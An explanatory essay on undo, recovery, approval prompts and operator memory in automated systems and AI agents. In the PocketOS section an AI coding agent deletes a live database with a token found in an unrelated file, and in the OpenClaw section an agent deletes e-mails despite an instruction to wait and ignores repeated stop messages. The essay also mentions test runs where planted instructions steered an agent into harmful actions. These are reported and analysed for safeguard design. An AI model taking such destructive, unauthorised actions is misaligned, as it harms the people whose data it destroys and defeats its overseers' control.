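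Undo may also encourage people to take risks. Dix and colleagues argue that even when undo works 99 percent of the time, some people will suffer losses they would have avoided by being careful. They don't conclude that people would be better off without undo, and in most cases people probably wouldn't be. If undo fixes 99 errors in 100, lasting errors increase only if people make more than 100 times as many errors as before. If it fixes 90 in 100, the threshold is ten times as many. An operator who hands work to several agents because "we can always roll it back" could plausibly reach that threshold, and undo may fail most often on the worst errors.

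### Undo for the operators of a mail server

Undo in a word processor protects one document. Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, extended the idea to the people who run whole servers, whose errors earlier studies had blamed for roughly 20 to 50 percent of outages. Suppose an operator sets up a spam filter wrongly and the server throws away good mail for six hours. Restoring last night's backup removes the bad filter but also loses everything users have done since. Brown and Patterson built an e-mail store that recovers in three steps:

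1. Rewind: the operator restores a snapshot of everything the server had stored, including its operating system, from before the error.
2. Repair: the operator corrects the filter, or makes any other change.
3. Replay: the undo system repeats what users and senders have done since the snapshot, such as delivering one message and deleting another, on the repaired server.

Replay works because the log records users' requests before the mail server processes them. Replaying a log of the server's results would reproduce any errors a bad filter had made. Each message also gets a permanent identifier, because mail servers number messages by position and those numbers change whenever a message arrives or disappears.

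Undo is difficult because people outside the system remember what happened before the repair. For example, the repaired filter might remove a message that somebody has already read. The undo system compares what each user originally saw with what the replay produces, and puts a message in the user's mailbox with an explanation of any difference and an apology. If a user deleted a message after reading text that the replay has changed, the system cancels the deletion and informs the user, who might have kept the new version.

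When the server wrongly rejects mail, the sender immediately gets a notice that delivery has failed but that the server will keep trying, typically for four hours. If the operator repairs the fault within that time, the message goes through. Once the sender has received a final rejection, the system won't deliver the message on replay, because the sender may already have taken other action.

Brown and Patterson measured the costs with simulated peak traffic for 10,000 users.

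| Cost | Result |
|---|---|
| Delay for users | From 62 milliseconds for an empty delivery session to 484 for the median session of reading mail |
| Storage | About three weeks of history on a 120-gigabyte disk |
| Rewind | 590 seconds, or about 8 seconds if the operator gives up the ability to undo the rewind |
| Replay | 1.3 times as fast as the original traffic |

The storage figure excludes useless data from a software bug, which had more than doubled the size of the log. Storage was cheap even then, but replay was slow. At 1.3 times the original pace, a full day of peak traffic would take more than 18 hours to replay. During that time, users could read their mail but not change anything, and new mail would wait. An operator who notices an error within minutes can therefore recover with much less disruption than one who notices it the next day.

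These measurements cover only the machine, and Brown and Patterson had not yet tested the system with human operators. An operator would have to notice the error, choose the right moment to rewind to and make a correct repair under pressure. The results show that undo for a whole server is possible with acceptable overhead, but not how often operators would use it successfully.

### The PocketOS deletion

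In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. The founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* while the data was still missing. By his account, the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing routine work in a test environment when it ran into a problem with a password or key, and it tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could also delete data.

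The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the volume's backups. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild them from payment records, calendars and confirmation e-mails. This was undo in Abowd and Dix's second sense, done by hand because no function was available. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

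Abdelwahab gives Railway's own account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. A person who deleted a volume on Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion sent through Railway's API took effect immediately and had no undo. The agent used the API, so the 48-hour window did not apply.

*Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Crane announced on 27 April, three days after the deletion, that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full. Abdelwahab explains that the old deletion command had made the backups look unavailable on the screen, and that Railway also keeps separate off-site backups for disasters. So for much of that weekend the database was recoverable, but the interface didn't show the operator that it was. By then PocketOS had restored the three-month-old copy, so any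 bookings its customers had entered there would have had to be combined with the recovered ones.

Railway changed its programming interface so that every deletion is now a soft delete, which marks the data as deleted but keeps it recoverable, in this case for 48 hours. It also delays the deletion of backups. Crane writes that every Railway token had full power, whereas Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed but the process for creating them made the broadest one the easiest to pick.

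A soft delete would have worked well here, because Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes. It also doesn't depend on anyone reading a prompt, which matters because people often approve dangerous actions. But a 48-hour window would be too short for the subscriber who phones nine days later. A soft delete also wouldn't help if an agent overwrote every record with wrong values, since that isn't a deletion, and it offers little protection if the same token can empty the bin.

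Other operators may not have a provider with a spare copy. An agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a TV show's finished season, and the show could not air (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*).

### Restoration, compensation and five classes of action

Recovery can mean restoration, which returns the exact earlier state, or compensation, which offsets the harm but leaves a difference. A shop that refunds a wrong charge a week later compensates the customer, who has been short of money in the meantime. *Human-Computer Interaction*, a textbook by Dix, Finlay and colleagues, makes a similar distinction between backward recovery, which returns to an earlier state, and forward recovery, in which the user accepts the current state and works from there towards the goal. Only forward recovery is possible when,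 for example, a sneeze knocks down a house of cards.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, turned this distinction into a classification for AI agents' tools, such as "send message" or "create table". They set three conditions for exact restoration:

- somebody or something has recorded the earlier state in full;
- whoever is acting already has the power to write that state back, without another person's help;
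- no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The PocketOS deletion met only the first condition, and even that was hidden from the operator. Crane needed Railway to restore the data, and customers had already arrived to find their bookings missing.

Waghmare and Sufi then sorted 536 tools from 20 servers into five classes, each with a suggested rule for when an agent may act.

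| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule | Share of tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Act | 62.1% |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the recorded state | Act, then notify | 5.8% |
| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance | 3.4% |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | 7.3% |
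| R4, irreversible | Nothing works | Never act without authorisation | 21.5% |

Most of the tools only read information. Of the 203 that change something, 115 are labeled irreversible and only 31 restorable. If the labels are right, recovery would be a weak general safeguard for agents.

However, the labels are drafts that the researchers produced with AI assistance. Sufi later reviewed a sample of tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, and classified 148 of them. Only 75 of these ratings matched the draft, while 67 were higher, meaning harder to reverse, and 6 were lower. The sample included all 31 tools labeled restorable in the draft, but Sufi placed only two tools in that class. Part of the disagreement was about whether to count the chance that an outsider sees a change before anyone reverses it. The percentages are also shares of tools, not actions, so they don't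 show how often an agent does something irreversible in daily work.

A tool name such as "close tab" may not be enough to tell whether the action can be reversed. Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens to unsaved text when an agent closes a browser tab. Reopening the tab restored text in a plain text box in the Chromium and Firefox versions they tested, but not in Safari. It did not restore unsaved text in a rich-text editor in any of the three.

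### Snapshots against merges

Restoring an earlier state exactly can destroy later work. In another set of tests, Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file and a colleague edit it afterward, then tried different ways of undoing the agent's edit. The table shows a made-up example using a two-paragraph file.

| State of the file | First paragraph | Second paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent's edit | Refunds take 5 days. | The office opens at 9. |
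| After the agent's mistaken edit | Refunds take 15 days. | The office opens at 9. |
| After the colleague's edit | Refunds take 15 days. | The office opens at 10. |
| Recovery by snapshot | Refunds take 5 days. | The office opens at 9. |
| Recovery by three-way merge | Refunds take 5 days. | The office opens at 10. |

Restoring the snapshot removes both the agent's error and the colleague's correction. The restored file will match the original version exactly, so comparing the two won't reveal that the correction was lost.

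A three-way merge compares the version the agent left with both the version before the agent's edit and the current version. In the first paragraph, only the older version differs from the agent's, so the merge takes the older text. In the second, only the current version differs, so the merge keeps the colleague's text. If the colleague had changed "15 days" to "15 working days", both versions would differ from the agent's in the same place. The merge has no rule for choosing between them, so it would leave the file unchanged and a person would have to decide.

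In the tests, the snapshot erased the colleague's later work in all four files where the colleague had edited a separate paragraph, while the merge preserved it in all four. When both edits fell on the same line, the snapshot erased the colleague's work and the merge deferred. A simpler safeguard, which restores the file only if nobody has touched it since the agent did, never lost anything but left the agent's error in place whenever a colleague had edited the file.

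Databases and version control produced the same kind of loss. When the agent had created a table and someone later added a row, deleting the table to undo this also removed the row, although the database then looked exactly as it had at the start. In Git, a version control program, an undo that stepped back one saved change removed a colleague's newer change from the project's latest version and left the agent's in place. Checking first that the latest change was still the agent's would prevent this.

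These tests used small, artificial files and included no simultaneous edits. A merge also compares text, not meaning. If the colleague had added a third paragraph apologising for the 15-day wait, the merge would have corrected the number but kept the apology. The operator therefore still needs to see what the recovery changed and what it left unchanged.

### Using reversibility to decide when to ask

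If people can judge only a few approval prompts well, it makes sense to save them for actions that can't be undone. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a browsing agent from Microsoft Research that works this way. Developers label each type of action in advance as always, maybe or never irreversible. The agent asks before uploading a file, which is always irreversible, but scrolls without asking because scrolling never is. Clicking a button may be irreversible, depending on the button, so a language model examines each click and decides whether to ask.

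Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 people use the system to order a pizza and do other tasks. Six saw no need to approve adding an item to the shopping cart, which is easy to reverse. Two found the number of approvals about right, and two preferred more than were strictly needed. Participants wanted to approve payments and e-mails. Four also asked for a third option besides yes and no. Woods and Sarter similarly wanted operators to be able to redirect a machine without taking over.

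Waghmare and Sufi estimated how many prompts such gating would produce. They took recordings of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working on test tasks and counted the points where different rules would have made it stop and ask. Some recordings included attacks in which planted instructions got the agent to do something harmful, and the researchers could identify the harmful action in 29 of these.

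| Rule | Prompts in 1,209 harmless runs | Harmful actions stopped for approval, of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before severe actions | 1,087 | 9 |
| Ask before anything that writes | 1,895 | 18 |
| Ask according to reversibility, counting web visits as ordinary reading | 1,891 | 18 |
| Ask according to reversibility, counting web visits as possible leaks | 1,904 | 29 |

The last rule produced nine more prompts than asking before every write, an increase of about half a percent, and covered 11 more harmful actions. It covered those 11 because it did not count web visits as ordinary reading. An agent that appears only to be reading can leak data by including it in the address of a page it requests. When web visits were counted as ordinary reading, classifying actions by reversibility produced four fewer prompts than asking before every write and caught no additional harmful actions.

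This kind of gating added little overhead, but it didn't spare the operator many interruptions. Both versions prompted the operator about 1.6 times per run, or before roughly one action in five. A likely reason is that the draft labels put 172 of the 203 tools that change something in classes where the agent would have to ask. To reduce the prompts, more actions would have to be truly restorable. The researchers tried this by assuming that the system saved a copy of private files before the agent added to them, but only 15 of the 59 such additions qualified, and just one of those was in a harmless run.

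Nobody answered the prompts in this exercise, so it doesn't show how many of the 29 actions a person would have refused. Whether an action needs a check also depends on how severe its effects could be, not only on whether it can be reversed. A wrong drug order that the pharmacy can cancel within the hour is reversible, but someone should still check it if the nurse may give the drug in ten minutes.

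### Stopping a system halfway

Operators often want to stop a system first, but stopping only prevents further actions and doesn't reverse those already taken. If a system is deleting 400 customer records at ten per second and the operator stops it after 15 seconds, 150 records are gone and 250 are safe. The operator then needs a list of the 150 and a way to restore them. The nine-second deletion at PocketOS was a single command, so a stop button could not have saved part of the data midway.

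Stopping partway can also leave things worse than finishing or never starting. A program that moves money between accounts might halt after taking it from the first and before adding it to the second. Databases avoid this by grouping such steps into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. Without transactions, the stop control should finish the current unit of work or reverse it, and the interface should show which it did. Some systems, such as an aircraft in flight, have no safe way to stop, so someone must take over flying when the pilot disconnects the autopilot.

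Magentic-UI, by Mozannar and colleagues, lets the user pause the agent at any point and take control of the browser at once. This works if the user is watching, but stopping the agent doesn't necessarily stop what it has started. An e-mail service will go on sending queued messages after the agent that queued them has halted. A stop control should therefore also cut off the agent's access to other services and cancel anything still pending there. It should not rely on the agent to follow a typed instruction, for the same reason that the Therac-25 needed a check outside its own software.

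### What no undo reaches

Disclosure is the clearest limit on what can be reversed, because an operator can delete a message from a public page but can't make its readers forget it. Brown and Patterson could rewind an entire mail server, but they did not address the problem of taking back e-mail already sent over the internet. Waghmare and Sufi classify intended disclosure to outsiders as irreversible even if the sender can delete the stored message.

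Physical harm can't be reversed. Stopping a drug pump doesn't remove the drug already in the patient's blood. An antidote might offset the drug's effect if someone gives it in time, but that is compensation, not reversal. Similarly, no later correction could undo the radiation doses that the Therac-25 had delivered.

Actions are harder to classify as reversible once other people have made decisions based on them. If a customer's booking disappears and they rent a car elsewhere, restoring the booking creates a second problem. Dix concluded from a formal analysis of undo among several users that some "nasty cases" will always remain, and suggested that designers concentrate on supporting people's own efforts to recover. Designers can do this by providing a record of what changed, who has seen it and what has happened since, which would have helped Crane more that Saturday than an undo button.

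For these kinds of actions, protection has to come beforehand, through a hard limit, a well-designed approval or a delay. A mail program that holds each message for thirty seconds postpones a disclosure rather than undoing it, which gives the sender time to cancel.

### What would show that recovery works

Evidence about recovery is scarce. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public documents about AI agents, mostly research papers. Of these, 40 clearly described how agents use tools and 37 clearly described how systems monitor agents, but only 2 clearly described recovery. Developers may have recovery methods that they don't describe, and the sample wasn't representative. Still, an operator trying to compare agents by how well people can repair their errors would find little information.

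An undo command or a backup is weak evidence that operators can reverse an action. Railway had backups, and its customer still went more than 30 hours without knowing whether the data would return. A better test would be a rehearsal in which an organisation plants realistic errors in a copy of its live system, including deletions, wrong overwrites and changes that colleagues have since built on, and asks its usual operators to recover without help from the system's designers. It would measure how long they took to notice the errors and to recover, how much data came back and how much later work survived. The last measure matters because a test that only compares the result with the original state would count restoring a snapshot as a complete success even if that erased a colleague's later edit.

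A few successful rehearsals are weak evidence that recovery is reliable. If recovery failed one time in 20, an organisation would have a 60 percent chance of seeing ten successes in a row. It would need 59 successes in a row to be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below one in 20, and 299 to be as confident that it is below one in 100. Software can run that many restorations overnight on test data, so the technical part is easy to check. Operators can't rehearse hundreds of times, so organisations that use the same tools would have to pool their results.

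If automatic restorations nearly always worked but operators often failed to restore data themselves, the interface would need improving, for instance by showing how long each deletion stays reversible. If operators recovered well but noticed errors too late, keeping soft-deleted data longer would help more. If recovery repeatedly destroyed later work, designers would have reason to replace snapshots with merges before letting agents act without asking.

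## How far should the machine remember and prompt for the operator?

A 48-hour window for restoring deleted records helps only operators who check the results before it closes. The interface could remind them to check. It could also spare their memory by keeping track of the dose a nurse has just read, the step a pilot has reached, or the instruction someone gave an AI agent an hour ago. But operators learn a system by working with it, so too much of this help may leave them without the knowledge they need when the machine fails.

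### What people can hold in mind

The rule of thumb that Shneiderman and colleagues quote, "seven plus or minus two chunks", comes from a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller. A chunk is whatever a person treats as one unit. The digits 1, 9, 4 and 5 are four chunks to someone who reads them separately, but one if they recognise the year the Second World War ended. In 2001 Nelson Cowan reviewed experiments that kept people from grouping items or silently repeating them, and put the limit of short-term memory at about four chunks.

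Cowan's figure is probably safer for interface design, because a busy operator has little chance to rehearse anything. Neither figure limits a menu to seven entries, since a person can reread the menu.

Operators who have to remember a value from one screen to the next sometimes get it wrong, and even rare errors add up. If a nurse transfers 40 values this way during a shift and gets one in 200 wrong, the chance of at least one wrong value is about 18 percent. The interface can avoid relying on the operator's memory by copying the value or keeping it in view.

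Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argues that operators in industrial control rooms should not have to page between displays to gather the information for one decision, or to find out about trouble in a part of the plant they aren't thinking about.

She also describes a kind of memory that isn't captured by limits of four or seven items. Someone controlling a plant by hand remembers predictions and decisions more than raw readings, for example that a tank will be full by ten o'clock and the inlet valve will need closing before then. This knowledge takes time to build, so operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Even if the system stores every reading, an operator who has to take over suddenly won't have made these predictions.

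### Forgetting the last step

Closure, the sense that a task is finished, lets people stop thinking about it, which causes trouble if a step remains. A bank customer may take the cash and leave the card in the machine, because getting the cash was the purpose of the visit. Psychologists call this a postcompletion error. It is a slip, since the customer knows to take the card.

People make this error often, but not every time. Byrne and Bovair (1997), in *A Working-Memory Model of a Common Procedural Error*, proposed that it happens when working memory is heavily loaded as the last step comes due. *The Effect of Interruptions on Postcompletion and Other Procedural Errors*, by Li, Blandford and colleagues (2008), describes the computer game they used to test the idea. Players switched on a "tracker", destroyed an enemy ship, and then had to switch the tracker off. Some also had to remember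 letters while they played. Players with a high memory capacity and no letters to remember forgot to switch off the tracker about 15 percent of the time, compared with about 75 percent for players with a low capacity who had to remember letters.

Those figures combine the effects of memory load and differences between people, so load alone does not explain the whole gap, and the size of its effect is less clear than the direction. *Human Error as an Emergent Property of Action Selection and Task Place-Holding*, which presents a later computer model of such errors, gives the interaction between capacity and load in this experiment as 45 percent.

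Li and colleagues then tested interruptions. Participants ran a simulated doughnut machine. They set its five compartments in order, pressed a button to make the doughnuts and read a report of how many they had made. Finally, they had to press the button again to clean the machine. In some rounds, the screen switched to a mental arithmetic task for 75 seconds. The table gives the average error rates of the 31 people whose results the researchers analysed.

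| When the interruption came | Forgot to clean the machine | Did a main step out of order |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately before the step | 29.8% | 22.6% |
| Earlier in the task | 8.9% | 1.1% |
| No interruption | 8.6% | 0.6% |

An interruption just before a step greatly increased errors, but an earlier one had little effect. Li and colleagues suggest that each step in a familiar procedure reminds people of the next, and that an interruption between two steps breaks this link. But even without interruptions, participants forgot the final step about 14 times as often as they performed a main step out of order.

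In a second experiment, participants had to clean the machine in only a third of the rounds, and a message at the start told them when. They had to click "OK" to dismiss the message, but this did not ensure that they acted on it at the end. They forgot to clean the machine in about 27 percent of the rounds that required it, compared with 16 percent of all rounds in the first experiment. The share of interrupted rounds was similar, so the increase probably comes from having less practice at the step, though the two experiments had different participants.

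Li and colleagues also summarise tests of remedies in the tracker game. A visual cue just before the last step eliminated the error, but an earlier cue had no reliable effect. Praise, criticism and retraining did no better than practice alone. Changing the task so that players had to switch off the tracker before they could finish also eliminated the error. Cash machines that return the card before releasing the cash use the same solution.

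The doughnut machine's report signalled closure before the work was complete. An AI agent's interface can do the same. Suppose an operator gives an agent temporary access to a customer database and has to withdraw it afterwards. When the agent displays "Task complete", the operator is likely to move on and leave the access in place. The interface could instead show "Records removed; agent still has access" next to a button that withdraws the access. It would be better still if the access expired when the task ended.

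### Checklists and the wrong engine

A paper checklist lists the steps of a procedure, but the crew still has to remember which step it has reached and inspect the aircraft to see whether each item is complete. An electronic checklist can do both jobs. If a fault changes what pilots must do when they land, some Boeing aircraft automatically add that step to the approach or landing checklist. Late prompts like this worked in the tracker game.

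*Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) describes a NASA flight-simulator test of two electronic checklists against a paper one. In the manual electronic version, the crew had to acknowledge each item, and the computer checked the item after a pilot touched it. The automatic version marked completed items without waiting for the crew. Twelve airline crews took part, four with each type of checklist.

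On the last flight, both engines lost performance after a bird strike at take-off. The right engine was damaged much more and produced very little thrust. An engine fire warning also came on for nine seconds, with no other sign of fire. Some crews shut down the left engine, the less damaged one.

Aviation Today (2000) reports that 25 percent of crews with paper checklists (one of four) shut down an engine, compared with 75 percent of crews with automatic electronic checklists (three of four). Five of the eight crews with electronic checklists made this error, so two of the four using the manual electronic version must have made it.

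| Checklist | What the crew does for each item | Crews that shut down the left engine |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | Reads it and checks the aircraft | 1 of 4 |
| Electronic, manual | Touches it, after which the computer checks it | 2 of 4 |
| Electronic, automatic | Deals only with items the computer finds incomplete or can't check | 3 of 4 |

A difference of two crews between groups of four is weak evidence. Four of the eight crews with paper or automatic checklists shut down the wrong engine. If the type of checklist made no difference, at least three of those four would be in the automatic group about 24 percent of the time by chance. All twelve crews landed safely. An expert observer in the cockpit also rated the automatic group highest for communication and decision making, at 4.3 out of 5, compared with 3.8 to 3.9 for the other groups.

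Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, suggest that the automatic version might cause such an error by encouraging crews to rely on the checklist's indication of the aircraft's state and gather less information from the aircraft itself. This is plausible, and the crews that kept both engines running did discuss more information about the aircraft. However, crews already inclined to investigate might have kept both running with any checklist.

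Mosier and colleagues also compared working from a checklist with working from memory, and saw the same danger in relying on memory. Crews can start a well-rehearsed sequence before anyone has worked out what is wrong. *Line Pilot Performance of Memory Items*, a study of Boeing 737 pilots, similarly warns that acting before analysing the situation can make it worse and make the original failure harder to identify. Making pilots remember more is therefore not a solution by itself. A checklist that displayed the thrust of both engines beside the item for shutting one down would spare pilots' memory and still direct them to the evidence.

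### What happens when the prompts stop

A larger but more artificial experiment gives clearer evidence about prompting. Skitka, in *Automation*, reports that 80 students performed simulated flying tasks that included responding to 100 events. Half of the students had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but their other instruments were always accurate.

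The aid gave no prompt for six of the events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, or 41 percent, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3 percent. On six other events, the aid gave bad advice that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it 65 percent of the time.

Yet the students with the aid gave more correct responses overall, 88.7 compared with 83.7, because the aid helped them on the 88 events for which it was right. If each group's error rates stayed the same, this advantage would disappear once the aid failed on about one event in five, compared with about one in eight in the experiment. That calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If the events the aid misses are the dangerous ones, the aid could do more harm than good at a much lower failure rate.

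As with Olson's pilots, telling operators to trust the machine less may not help. The students underestimated the aid, thinking it announced about 81 percent of events when it announced 94 percent, and still depended on it. Aviation Today describes another simulator study in which airline pilots also acted differently from what they said they believed. Virtually all of them shut down an engine in response to a false fire message. Afterwards they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

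Nuclear plants and other industrial sites face the same choice when they move their procedures from paper to a computer. The computer can display the current step, fetch the readings that step refers to and check whether a condition is met. At Three Mile Island, such a system might have flagged the hot pipe below the relief valve, but the supervisor could have explained away the flag just as he explained away the temperature reading.

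Bainbridge is concerned with events that no procedure covers. Plant managers expect operators to notice when the instructions don't fit and to fill the gaps, yet train them to follow instructions. An operator who has mostly confirmed a computer's steps gets little practice at recognising when the steps are wrong.

### Bainbridge's objection

The main irony in Bainbridge's paper is that designers automate what they can and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of jobs, including taking over when the automation fails. The automation also removes the daily practice that would make a takeover likely to succeed.

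Manual skill suffers first. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, and the process settles smoothly. An inexperienced one overcorrects, so the process swings above and below the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may control the plant like a beginner. If the readings then swing, the operator can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last adjustment was clumsy. Operators usually take over because something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

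Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades. People recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and Bainbridge argues that this knowledge develops only through use and feedback, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. She adds that the first automated plants may have depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand. If so, the problem would appear only when those people retired, which is a good reason not to judge an automated system by its first few years.

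Monitoring doesn't maintain skills either. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. The traditional remedy is to make operators write readings in a log, but "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are." She also wonders whether operators might learn less about a plant from a display so good that it required no thought, because people remember information better when they have to think about its meaning.

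Norman replied that the real problem is poor feedback. Better feedback would help an operator know what the plant is doing, but it wouldn't teach the operator how to steady the plant by hand, so Bainbridge's argument still holds on this point.

Her paper argues mostly from other people's studies, and she reports that those studies conflict. In one comparison, people controlled a simple process better by hand but a complex cockpit simulator better with an autopilot. In another, pilots using an autopilot planned in less depth when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal but more when the aircraft itself had an emergency, perhaps because the autopilot freed them to think. Relieving operators of some work can therefore help them in a crisis, if they still know enough to use the time well.

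Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that isn't feasible. Nobody can simulate a fault they haven't thought of, so the practice should teach general problem-solving strategies as well as set responses. A highly reliable system may need the most training, because its operators rarely have to intervene. The need for this training is easy to overlook when automation is introduced to save labour.

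### Evidence of skill loss in colonoscopy

A 2025 study of colonoscopy gave Bainbridge's argument some support. In *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported results from four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the video during an examination. They counted only examinations that doctors performed without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before the centres introduced the AI and in 22.4 percent in the three months afterwards.

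That is about a fifth fewer patients, and the doctors were experienced. The 95 percent interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But the study compared two periods rather than randomly assigning doctors to use AI. The patients may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for, and the doctors' workload or other conditions may have changed.

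Three months is also a short time for a skill built over thousands of examinations to fade. The doctors might instead have become less watchful because they were used to the AI pointing out growths. The remedy depends on which explanation is right, since more practice would help restore a lost skill, while a lapse in attention might need a clear signal that the AI is off. Researchers could test this by following the same doctors through several weeks without AI, because attention might recover within days and a lost skill would presumably take longer.

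### Supervising several agents

Someone who runs several AI agents has to remember what each one is doing, what it is waiting for and what to tell it later. Air traffic controllers have a similar job. In *Prospective memory in dynamic environments*, Stone, Dismukes and Remington gave people a task resembling air traffic control in which they had to carry out some instructions after a delay. People who directed more aircraft forgot more of these instructions. People forgot no more after a delay of three or five minutes than after one minute. They also forgot more when they had to repeat a spoken text aloud, presumably because it kept them from silently rehearsing the instructions.

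If this carries over to AI agents, the number of agents matters more than how long each one takes. If each of five agents needs attention every ten minutes, the operator gets a request every two minutes on average. Each request can interrupt work on another agent and stop the operator rehearsing what comes next. In the Microsoft study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants ran three tasks at once and missed many errors. Nobody ran the same tasks one at a time, so the results don't show how much divided attention contributed.

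In the doughnut experiments, interruptions did most of their damage immediately before a step that someone had to remember. An inexpensive improvement would be for the interface to hold routine requests from other agents until the operator finishes the current step, though urgent requests would still have to interrupt. The interface could also let the operator enter an instruction such as "when the invoices are ready, check the tax rate" and display it when the invoices are ready.

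### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026, an AI agent reportedly lost an instruction that its user was relying on. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, had connected the agent, OpenClaw, to an e-mail inbox and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting messages anyway, according to Yue's account, which Willison (2026) reproduces.

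Yue attributed this to compaction. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a task produces more, the agent's software may replace the earlier part with a summary. Yue's inbox was large enough to trigger this, and by Yue's account the summary left out the instruction to wait.

Yue then used a phone to try to stop the agent. A screenshot shows Yue asking at 6:00 pm what was going on, then writing "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, including one to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of messages to keep. Yue had to run to the computer to stop it.

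Accounts differ on how much the agent deleted. Goldman (2026) reports that it deleted the entire inbox, while OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an AI-generated summary, puts the number in the hundreds. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes only an attempt to delete messages. The list of messages to keep makes it doubtful that the agent planned to delete everything. Yue could probably have restored the messages if they went to Gmail's trash folder, which normally keeps them for 30 days.

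The cause is also uncertain, because the explanation is Yue's own. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, someone suggested that other instructions might have told the agent to be proactive. Yue replied that all such instructions Yue could find had been deleted beforehand, and that this part remained unexplained. Compaction also wouldn't fully explain why the agent carried on after the new messages. It may have been working through its commands without reading those messages.

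Goldman reports that Yue called it a "rookie mistake", though many careful people would have taken weeks of success on a small test inbox as evidence that the arrangement was safe. If the small inbox never triggered compaction, the test could not have shown what compaction would do to the instruction. A useful test would have needed an inbox as large as the real one, filled with disposable copies of messages.

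Like the doughnut machine's message about cleaning, the instruction to wait came at the start, was followed by a lot of other material, and didn't appear again when it was due. A designer can address both cases by repeating the instruction just before the action it governs, even though a program that summarises text is not much like a distracted person. The agent's software could keep the user's restrictions in a separate file and add them to the context after every compaction.

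That would make the failure less likely, but a model can still misread or disregard an instruction in its context. Giving the agent permission to read messages but not delete them would be safer. The agent could then propose a list of deletions, which a separate program would carry out only after the user approved. Yue's rule would hold even if it disappeared entirely from the agent's context. A button that cut off the agent's access would let the user stop it without typing a message.

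The separate program would also protect against the operator forgetting. After the agent has behaved well for weeks, the operator might forget that it had been told to wait, or forget to repeat the rule when connecting a new inbox. A safety rule should not depend on the operator or the agent remembering it.

### Deciding what to offload

These findings don't support offloading everything or nothing. They suggest different places for different kinds of information.

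| What someone has to remember | Where to keep it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A value from another screen | On the current screen | Copying it exactly takes no judgement |
| A step due later | In a prompt that appears when the step is due | People often forget earlier reminders |
| Whether a step is complete | In the checklist, next to the reading that shows it | The operator still looks at the system |
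| How to diagnose and run the system by hand | In the operator's own memory, with regular practice | The operator needs it when the machine fails |
| A rule that prevents serious harm | In a control that neither the operator nor the agent can bypass by forgetting | Both can lose an instruction |

The fourth row is the hardest to apply, because practice takes time and working by hand causes errors. It also matters only if the operator will have to take over. Pilots need to practise flying by hand because an aircraft in flight can't wait for a repair, but a company can wait for a repair to its billing program, so its staff don't need to practise long division.

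Whether prompting does more good than harm depends on how often the machine fails and how bad the results are. Suppose prompting prevents ten small errors in every 1,000 tasks but makes the operator 20 percentage points more likely to mishandle a machine failure. If a mishandled failure is 100 times as bad as a small error, prompting does more harm than good once the machine fails more than once in 2,000 tasks. If regular practice cut the 20 points to five, that threshold would rise to one failure in 500 tasks.

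Nobody knows the real values for most systems, but a long trial could estimate them. Researchers would randomly assign crews to full prompting, full prompting plus a weekly session of running the system by hand, or prompts only on request. They would count errors in ordinary work for at least a year, since knowledge fades slowly. Every few months, they would also run an unannounced simulator session in which the prompts failed or gave bad advice. The crews should include people who have never run the system by hand, because experienced crews might do well by using skills that their successors would never acquire.

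The NASA checklist study was far too small for this purpose. If 25 percent of crews made a serious error with one design and 50 percent with another, researchers would need about 58 crews for each design to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. An airline could collect data from that many crews during the simulator sessions its pilots already attend. The trial should also record what crews looked at before they acted, because crews that checked both engines and misjudged them need more practice at diagnosis, while those that looked only at the checklist need a different checklist.

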